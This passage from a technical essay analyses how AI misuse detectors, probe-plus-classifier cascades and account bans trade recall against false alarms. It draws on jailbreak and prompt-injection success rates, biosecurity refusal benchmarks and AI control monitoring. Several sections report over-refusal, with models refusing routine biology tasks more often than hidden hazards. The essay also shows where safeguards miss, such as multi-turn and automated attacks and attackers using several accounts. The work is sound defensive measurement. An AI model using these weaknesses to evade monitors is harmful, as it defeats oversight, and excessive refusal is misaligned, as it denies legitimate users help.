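Viola and Jones called finding the best combination of stages, sizes and thresholds "a tremendously difficult problem" and settled for fixed targets at each stage. With only two detectors, an operator can try many pairs of thresholds on labelled traffic, provided the test covers the whole cascade, since moving the first threshold changes which cases reach the second detector. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) studies a probe backed by a larger model, where the operator can either fix the number of calls to the larger model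 and maximise safety, or fix the level of safety and minimise the calls. AI control, the oversight of possibly misaligned models by weaker monitors, also involves allocating a limited review budget, because people usually choose which cases to audit by a monitor's suspicion score, as Zanolini (2026) notes in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*.

### Both must fire, or either may fire

A cascade intervenes only if both detectors fire. An operator can also intervene if either does, which catches more harm and raises more false alarms. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have long faced this choice. A sensor that fails to report a real emergency puts lives at risk, and one that reports a false emergency stops production, which they call a spurious trip. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) works through the common arrangements:

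| Arrangement | Chance of failing in an emergency | Spurious trips, relative to one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 1 |
| Two, either may fire | 0.14% | 2 |
| Two, both must fire | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| Three, any two must fire | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

With two sensors, each rule improves one kind of error and doubles the other. Three sensors with a two-vote rule improve both, at the cost of more equipment. The same rules give the following results for detectors with 95% recall, a 1% false positive rate and independent errors:

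| Rule | Harmful queries caught, of 100 | Benign queries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Either of two | 99.75 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Both of two | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Any two of three | 99 | 298 | 25% |

The two-of-three rule looks best for most purposes, but it requires at least two detectors to run on every query, and a third when they disagree. The either-may-fire rule also saves little computing, because the second detector must check every query the first did not flag.

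Shared causes weaken all of these gains. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds a term for the fraction of false trips that affect every sensor at once. Kenexis' figures match Ye's formulas with that fraction set to zero. If it were 5%, requiring both sensors to fire would cut spurious trips to about a twentieth of the single-sensor rate instead of 1/1,550, and a third sensor would make almost no difference. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a welder's flame setting off a fire detection system. A second flame detector facing the same welder would probably go off too. They also warn that false trips and missed emergencies can have different shared causes. For example, a stuck valve may fail to close but will not close by accident. For AI detectors, this means measuring the correlation between their errors separately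 on benign and harmful queries.

When either detector can trigger the intervention, the correlation between their misses matters most. Two independent detectors with 95% recall both miss one harmful query in 400, but with a correlation of 0.3 they both miss about one in 60. Any one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards could likewise block a request. With six layers, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 47% predicted from attacking each layer separately. A seven-layer version refused 83% of benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, although only 60% were refused by at least one layer when the layers were tested separately. Some layers changed the prompt or the way the model generated its answer, which led to refusals that no layer caused alone. The seven-layer version cut successful attacks to 2%, but its best single layer cut them to 3% while refusing only 26% of the same benign prompts.

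High false-alarm rates can also cause misses. Ye notes that frequent spurious trips make plant operators distrust a shutdown system and sometimes bypass it. Axelsson's security officer reacts less drastically, by ignoring the alarms.

### Repeated attempts and account-level thresholds

An attacker whose query is blocked can send another. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The operator can reduce this chance by banning an account after a set number of flags. With a ban at the third flag, the attacker fails only if the detector catches all of the first three tries, so the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.95³, about 14%.

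Benign users collect flags too. Lundteigen and Rausand model the number of spurious trips over a period with the Poisson distribution, which also suits false alarms on an account. If a user can expect m false alarms, the chance of exactly n is

mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ n!

If a system bans users after three flags, a user who sends 1,000 benign queries to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has a 99.7% chance of being banned, with ten flags expected on average. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the average falls to 0.5 flags and the chance of a ban to about 1.4%, which would still ban about 14,000 out of every million such users.

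A cascade can lower the false positive rate enough to make bans practical, but only if its detectors rarely flag the same benign queries. If their errors are independent, the two-stage cascade in the example flags 0.01% of benign queries, and a user who sends 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being banned. That chance rises to almost 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.1. The cascade's lower recall also raises the attacker's chance of succeeding before the third flag from 14% to just over 25%.

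Flags also need to expire. At the 0.05% rate, a benign user who sends 10,000 queries has an 88% chance of reaching three flags, so a lifetime limit of three would eventually ban most heavy users. Errors also accumulate within conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate as the share of safe sequences, such as whole conversations, that a monitor wrongly flags. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages would interrupt about 18% of safe 20-message conversations if its errors were independent. To interrupt only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.05% per message. A 1% error budget is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the rate applies to messages or conversations.

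All of these figures assume that each query is an independent draw with the same error rate. This is clearly wrong for benign users, because someone who works in a sensitive field sends similar queries every day. The detector mentioned earlier, which flags 12% of benign security prompts, would on average flag a security specialist for the third time after about 25 such prompts. An average error rate of 0.05% could also mean that 1% of users have a 5% rate and everyone else has none. About 1% of users would then be banned within 1,000 queries, close to the 1.4% calculated above, but they would include practically everyone in the group with the 5% rate.

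Attackers' tries are not independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an older Anthropic model against instructions hidden in the material it reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some attacks probably fail nearly every time they are repeated, so the independence formula overstates how much repetition helps. The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each refusal, and a wording that has worked once will probably work again. After an attacker's first success, the detector's average recall is therefore a poor guide to whether it will catch that attacker's next query.

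Bans are also less effective when one person has several accounts. An attacker with seven accounts gets at least 21 tries before losing the last one, which brings the chance of success back to about 66%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on two later Anthropic models, calls banning individual accounts almost useless against foreign adversaries. Account-level thresholds are more useful against people who cannot easily replace an account, for instance because the operator verifies their identity, but a mistaken ban is also harder for those people to get around.

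## Measuring base rates and error rates when harm is rare

The calculations so far took the base rate, recall and false positive rate as known. In practice an operator has to estimate them, usually from different samples. To estimate the false positive rate, the operator runs the detector on ordinary traffic, or on prompts that experts consider benign, and counts the flags. Ordinary traffic contains too few harmful requests to measure recall, so experts write some, or outsiders attack the safeguard, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. The operator has to estimate the base rate from real traffic, but finding the harmful requests in it takes a detector, which makes errors of its own.

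Recall measured on a test set applies to the requests its writers thought of, which may be easier or harder to detect than those attackers send. Writers often choose hard ones on purpose. For the emotional reliance and mental health tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard, but multiplying its miss rate by the number of harmful queries in real traffic would give the wrong number of misses.

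### Published base rates

The most detailed published figures concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show three kinds of warning sign:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% |

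The base rate for psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message. For suicide, the definitions also differ, because the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead counted conversations, using about 1.5 million with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic, roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

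OpenAI calls its figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a great deal. Rearranging the formula for the flag rate shows why:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the million-query example, the flag rate is 1.0094%, and the correct error rates give an estimated base rate of 0.01%. If the operator believed the false positive rate was 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would double, and at 1.01% it would be negative. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes nearly four million benign queries.

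Having people check the flagged cases avoids this problem, because the base rate also equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall. But this calculation still requires the recall. An operator who assumes 95% recall when the true figure is 50% will underestimate the base rate by almost half. OpenAI's announcement gives neither the recall nor the false positive rate behind its estimates.

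No AI company appears to have published a comparable rate for biological, chemical or cyber misuse by the public. The nearest figure for biology comes from a mistake that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything they had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use,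 meaning the information could serve research or do harm.

Even if all 62 had been harmful, the base rate would be only about one in two million exchanges. At that rate, about one in 21,000 flags from a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. Using the raw count of 1,197 would have given a base rate 19 times higher, because testers produce far more alarming text than anyone else. The lower rate may not apply to the public, since a contractor working for a known employer has more to lose than an anonymous user. It also leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed.

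Other published figures are counts from which a base rate can't be calculated. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had made such requests since summer 2025. Dividing by the number of ChatGPT users would give the share whom OpenAI noticed, which could be much smaller than the share who asked. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but the company bans accounts for many reasons, including use from unsupported regions. For cyber misuse, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage against Ukrainian and European governments and large thefts of customer data. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says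 that they are not typical. An operator setting a threshold for any of these harms therefore has to try a wide range of base rates and see whether the decision changes.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a detector flags none of n benign cases. If its false positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3 ÷ n. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that it is below 0.05%, the level in the earlier account-ban example, takes 6,000 benign cases with no flags. If the detector flags one, the operator needs about 9,500 cases.

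The same rule applies to misses, but test cases are much harder to get. A detector that catches all 100 prompts in a harmful test set may still miss up to 3% of such prompts. Confirming the 0.02% miss rate in Qian's highest-stakes example would require the detector to catch every one of 15,000 dangerous cases.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 trials of a model typically produce no failure, which does not mean the failure rate is zero. By the rule above, 2,000 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 1,500 failures per million. Estimating a rare rate takes far more data than putting an upper bound on it. To get within a fifth of the true value, an operator needs to observe about 100 errors, which means labelling about a million cases if one in 10,000 goes wrong. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points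 out that people use these models so much that events developers never saw are likely to become prominent after release.

One way to reduce the labelling, described in the ALE paper, is to measure failures at several points between a model and a less safe variant of it, where failures are more common, and extrapolate the trend back to the original. This estimates how often the model fails on a given prompt, but it does not help estimate the base rate, which depends on what people send.

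The 3 ÷ n rule also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the traffic the detector will face. Six thousand messages from 60 users provide far less information than 6,000 independent cases, because each user's messages resemble one another. Running one prompt ten times measures how much the answers vary by chance but adds no information about other prompts.

### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

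Many operators have people review flagged cases, which gives a good estimate of precision but no estimate of recall. In the million-query example, reviewers would find 95 harmful queries among 10,094 flags. If the traffic had contained 1,000 harmful queries and the detector had caught the same 95, the reviewers would have seen almost the same results, although recall would have been 9.5% instead of 95%. Online platforms that estimate their errors from appeals have a similar problem, since users rarely appeal when their own posts are left up.

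Anthropic's contractor platforms are an extreme case. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so nothing from those platforms reached a reviewer for eleven months. Anyone watching only the review queue would have seen no sign of a problem. Anthropic could investigate later because it still had the raw transcripts. Staff read a random 30 of the 378 transcripts from safeguard testing. By the 3 ÷ n rule, even if a sample of 30 is clean, up to a tenth of such transcripts could be something worse. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not flagged.

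Auditing a random sample of unflagged traffic is nearly useless for measuring misses when they are rare. If there are five misses in a million queries, an audit of 10,000 unflagged queries would find 0.05 of them on average and would have a 95% chance of finding none. Finding none would still be consistent with almost 300 misses in the million, which would put recall at only 24%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, people would have to read 45% of the unflagged queries, which would take about 37,000 hours at five minutes each.

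Sampling by score is much more efficient. Suppose four of the five misses are among the 1% of unflagged queries with the highest scores, just below the threshold. If reviewers read 5,000 queries from that 1% and 5,000 from the rest, they should find about two misses instead of 0.05. To estimate the total, the operator weights each miss found by the number of queries it represents. A miss in the top group counts as two, since reviewers read about half of that group, and a miss in the rest counts as 196.

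Because of the second weight, a single miss found among the low-scoring queries would raise the estimate by 196, and finding none would still leave room for almost 600 misses there. Sampling by score is good at finding misses that the detector nearly caught but poor at ruling out harmful queries that it gave very low scores, the kind of query a skilled attacker would try to produce. Choosing queries by a second detector's score can help if the two detectors tend to miss different queries.

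An operator also has to decide whether the aim is to find misses or to estimate how often they occur. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes these aims. In active testing, researchers choose test cases unevenly to estimate performance efficiently, while the paper's own method runs extra trials on the prompts most likely to reveal failures that a first round missed. Such a search can supply examples for retraining, but without weights to correct for the uneven selection, its results are a poor basis for estimating the overall miss rate.

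### Errors in the labels

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false reports of harm than there are real cases. Suppose reviewers of the 10,094 flagged queries correctly label 99% of the harmful ones and 99% of the benign ones. They would mark 94 of the 95 harmful queries as harmful, along with 100 of the 9,999 benign ones. Measured precision would be 1.9%, about twice the true figure. If they labelled all million queries with the same accuracy, they would mark about 10,100 as harmful when only 100 are, overstating the base rate a hundredfold. In a random audit of 10,000 unflagged queries, they would report about 100 misses, when the expected number of real misses is 0.05.

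Having a second person read everything marked harmful removes most of these mistakes with little extra work, provided the same cases don't confuse both readers. In practice, experts disagree much more than 1% of the time. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed in 71% to 77% of cases when judging whether ChatGPT's responses to distressed users were desirable. They were judging responses rather than users' messages, but deciding whether a message shows suicidal intent is probably no easier.

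Wrong labels also limit how accurately a test set can measure error rates. If 2% of the prompts in a harmful set are really benign, a perfect detector would appear to have 98% recall. Similarly, an operator who treats all ordinary traffic as benign will count real detections as false alarms. The effect is small when the false positive rate is 1%. But the two-stage cascade described earlier, with independent errors, flags about 100 benign queries and 90 harmful ones, so counting all 190 as false alarms would nearly double its measured false positive rate.

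### Independent tests in biology

Two groups outside the large AI companies have published tests that measure both kinds of error in biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, each of which passed three rounds of review. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts, of which 249 concern catastrophic risks, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, and 149 concern dual-use research that SecureBio would open to verified scientists. The other 144 are benign, though many touch on sensitive subjects such as virology and biosafety. The team gave every prompt ten times to each of 52 models, and three smaller models voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for.

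Refusal of the harmful prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and the benign prompts it refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones. Misses were also concentrated by subject. One theme, which the group does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the misses of the four models that refused the most harmful prompts, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A safeguard with an average recall of 95% can therefore still miss most harmful prompts on a particular subject.

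Nearly three quarters of BioTIER's prompts are harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic, so about 92% of Sonnet 4.6's refusals in the test were correct. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one refusal in 2,500 would be correct. That figure is too pessimistic, because most real biology questions are more clearly harmless than BioTIER's benign prompts, but the test doesn't show by how much. Whether a refusal is correct also depends on who is asking, so refusing one of the 149 dual-use prompts would be a false alarm if the user were a verified virologist.

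The results changed within weeks. When the group retested four of the models on 2 July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the harmful prompts, up from 45.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. Refusal rates on the benign prompts changed by about two percentage points or less for all four. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this as evidence that a model can become safer without refusing more legitimate questions. The improvement in Gemini's refusals is large and real, but 144 benign prompts are too few to establish that it refuses no more legitimate questions than before. Even a model that answers all 144 could be refusing up to 2% of similar questions, and an increase from 0.1% to 1% would produce ten times as many false alarms and probably go unnoticed.

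BioTIER used single, direct questions in English, without attempts to trick the model, and did not grade how useful the harmful answers were. Several AI firms and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, helped pay for its development. According to the paper, the funders had no part in the design or analysis. Developers have begun to cite the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model scored 64.6% on the harmful prompts, second among 13 models, and notes that a high refusal rate does not show how much is lost when a model refuses legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly, and uses sets of three prompts that have the same wording but name biological targets of different risk.

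*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the safeguards were reacting to alarming words.

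Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both groups. They had refused about 95% of BioTIER's harmful prompts, but none refused more than 62% of the concealed hazards. A recall figure is therefore of little use without a description of the harmful requests used to measure it.

Refusals by commercial models can come from several safeguards at once. To test detectors alone, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* took 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones, pasted the data files into the text, and ran six openly available classifiers on each task three times, taking the majority verdict. The post gives both error rates for four of them:

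| Classifier | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its most aggressive threshold | 24% | over 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, but a flag from it multiplies the odds of harm by only about 1.4. Under the earlier decision rule, an operator needs a factor of ten if the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and B is 1,000 times C. Some of the model's successes may have been accidental. Its category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and three times on real threats. The model flagged other threats as "Code Interpreter Abuse", perhaps because they contained scripts or sequence files.

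Mistral's Shieldstral had an area under the ROC curve of 0.41, where random guessing gives 0.5. With only 73 tasks, the margin of error is about 0.13 either way, so the data are consistent both with LatchBio's conclusion that Shieldstral ranks threats as safer than routine work and with random guessing. Llama Guard 4's recall could likewise be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%.

The choice of tasks matters even more than their number. The task writers gave the hazardous tasks innocent wording and left alarming vocabulary in the routine ones, so a detector that relies on wording was bound to do badly on both. LatchBio acknowledges that the tasks differ from some classifiers' training data but argues that a safety classifier should handle them anyway. The results are good evidence of how the classifiers handle an expert who hides a hazard in a data file, but weak evidence of how they handle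 a novice who asks for a weapon outright or a student with an ordinary biology question.

LatchBio also has a stake in the outcome because it runs AI agents for biologists and would benefit from safeguards that interrupt them less. It helped write the benchmark and ran the agent tests on its own platform. Outsiders cannot easily check the labels, since only two of the 107 tasks are public. SecureBio likewise releases BioTIER only on request. Both groups restrict access because the prompts could be misused. The restrictions also make it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

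## Experiments with cheap probes backed by stronger classifiers

The first stage of a cascade runs on every query, so it has to use little compute. A probe adds almost none because it reads activations the model already produces while answering. Since 2025, researchers have tested cascades in which a probe screens everything and a language model checks the suspicious cases. Anthropic has run one such cascade on a month of real traffic.

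### Choosing which cases to escalate

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. Most such requests are legitimate, so the detector is meant to select cases for closer inspection. The training data was about 8,000 conversations written by the language model GPT-4o, and the test data was six datasets from other sources. The best probe design needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a classifier with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

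At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models should be the sole basis for acting on users, but that a probe could serve as a first filter at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. That would limit how much compute the filter saves, because a second stage that runs on a fifth of all traffic still uses at least a fifth of the compute needed to run it on everything.

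The experiments compared three ways of choosing cases for the language model: sending those with the highest probe scores, the lowest, or the ones nearest the median. They also compared three ways of setting the final score: keeping the higher of the two scores, averaging them, or replacing the probe's score with the language model's. Sending the cases nearest the median and averaging the scores worked most consistently. The probe is least sure about the cases near the median, and averaging uses the information in both scores, which helps if the two detectors make different mistakes.

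The operator's budget was the share of cases sent to the language model, from 10% to 100%. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task did as well checking only the 40% of cases with probe scores nearest the median as it did judging every case without a probe. When the language model was stronger than the probe, the cascade typically reached a given level of performance with a half to a third of the computing. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, did slightly better alone than in any cascade, though a cascade came close with much less computing. A weak second stage can make results worse than the probe's own, and averaging in the scores of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, made them much worse.

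The preference for middle scores depends on the test data, in which half the cases were high-stakes. The median score therefore lies near the boundary between the two groups, and the highest scores belong to cases the probe already gets right. In the earlier million-query example, only 100 queries are harmful, so the median query is an ordinary benign one. Using the stronger classifier on queries near the median would find almost no harmful ones, whereas the top 1% of scores would contain about 95 of them. McKenzie and colleagues advise against middle selection in a deployed system, where the probe would be used to flag cases for further processing.

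Two other choices limit what an operator can learn from the budget results. The researchers removed conversations whose stakes GPT-4o found ambiguous, although a second opinion should matter most in those cases. They also measured each budget's benefit by the area under the ROC curve. The results therefore show that a probe and a language model can complement each other, but not how much recall an operator would get from a given budget at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

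### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, worked on a narrower problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set the threshold by giving each kind of error a weight:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Flagging an ordinary prompt | 50 |
| Missing an attack | 5 |
| Flagging a benign security question that resembles an attack | 2 |

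The chosen threshold minimises the weighted average of the error rates on validation data. That data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the last weight affected how the researchers compared detectors but not where they put the threshold. Lowering the threshold was worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms added at least ten points of recall, a likelihood ratio of 10. As with an error budget, the implied severity of a miss depends on the base rate. These weights make a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one query in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 times as bad if one in a million is.

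Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it because too many attacks got through. For the probe design they eventually selected, the change cut misses on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% but raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. In a million queries with 100 attacks, the probe would catch about eight more attacks and produce about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught.

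The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the benign security questions, nearly ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. False alarms on these questions had a weight of 2, compared with 50 for ordinary prompts. If such questions are 25 times rarer than ordinary prompts, these weights treat every individual false alarm equally, so the lower weight does not necessarily mean that a security professional's inconvenience counts for less. The false alarms would still fall mostly on the same small group of people.

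The main difficulty was that the probes met inputs unlike their training data. Training on very long prompts was expensive, so most of the probes learned from short ones. The researchers then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, on conversations that became malicious over several turns, and on attacks that another model had generated automatically:

| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated attacks missed |
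|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

A probe that averages over the whole prompt works acceptably on short attacks but misses nearly all long ones, because a harmful sentence has almost no effect on an average over 900,000 tokens. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead causes false alarms, because a long benign prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages. This fixed the problem with length, but the probe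 still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and two fifths of the automated ones.

In the cascade, the probe has two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The probe can therefore flag a prompt on its own, which it could not do in a cascade that requires both detectors to flag it. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts that the most accurate version sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same to check, those shares would reduce the cost by a factor of about 12 or 33, respectively.

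The savings are much better established than the gain in accuracy. Most of the cascades' confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curve by trying many thresholds on the test data itself, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They say that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, but they do not report a flag rate or escalation rate from real traffic.

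Training data can matter as much as the design of the probe. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes meant to detect malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads. A probe with standard training flagged 80% of "clean twins", conversations that matched the attacked ones but contained no attack, and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data and changing the classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In a simulated cascade where 1% of the material carried an attack, the new probe stopped 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while the standard one stopped 79% with about the same number of second checks. The simulation assumed that the second check never missed an attack, so the 95% and 79% are upper limits.

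### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on cascades began with Constitutional Classifiers, a system without a cascade that it introduced in 2025 to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what a model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a field.

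Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to make the safeguard cheaper and harder to beat. They concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared four systems:

- Their own version of the 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer.
- An "exchange classifier" judged the answer together with the prompt, because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. It cost 50% more.
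- A two-stage cascade used a small language model to decide which exchanges a larger one should check.
- The final system replaced the small language model with a probe and combined the probe's score with the larger model's.

In the third system, the researchers set the two thresholds by different rules. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when used alone. This is a Neyman-Pearson budget that uses a fixed flag rate in place of the false positive rate. They set the first-stage threshold low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage, which leaves most of the miss budget for the second stage.

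The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If a second-stage check uses 1 unit of compute, the average exchange uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of those units, or 77%, which matches the paper's figure. Eliminating the second stage's compute would therefore have saved less than a quarter of the total, so any larger saving had to come from the first stage.

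The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, mainly because its second-stage model was newer and better optimised. That model alone reduced compute threefold, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The simple arithmetic above predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures could account for much of the difference.

### How the probe scores an answer

At each token the model generates, the final system's probe multiplies activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a logit of 0 means even odds and 3 means about 20 to 1. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

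A single odd token can produce a high score, and one flag is enough to stop the answer, so the researchers smooth the scores. During training, they average the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so the probe has to find evidence of harm across a whole run of text. In use, they keep a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

Another problem was that the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to raise its score during that opening. The researchers instead weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed logit. Low-scoring positions then get little weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score even if the answer later becomes harmful. In a benign exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large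 weight and therefore a large penalty. In tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and the combination worked best.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards. With every detector set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the larger language-model classifier. But it flagged more benign scientific requests, so using it alone would have caused more false alarms for scientists.

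When the probe's score passes the escalation threshold, the larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system calculates:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 3. If the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, and if it gives 1, the combined score is 2.1. Strong evidence from one detector can therefore outweigh mild doubt from the other, whereas a rule requiring both to fire would clear the exchange whenever either fell short of its threshold. The probe's score also still counts after escalation, but the first stage still limits recall.

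Nearly equal weights have a theoretical justification. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add, and an equal-weighted average ranks cases in the same order as a sum. In the researchers' tests, equal weighting was close to the best choice for this pair. They chose the best weights using the test attacks, which slightly overstates the combination's performance.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining two language-model classifiers, even though the second pair costs more to run. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small language model's scores did. These results support using detectors of different designs to reduce shared misses, but they provide little evidence about shared false alarms.

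### The final system on real traffic

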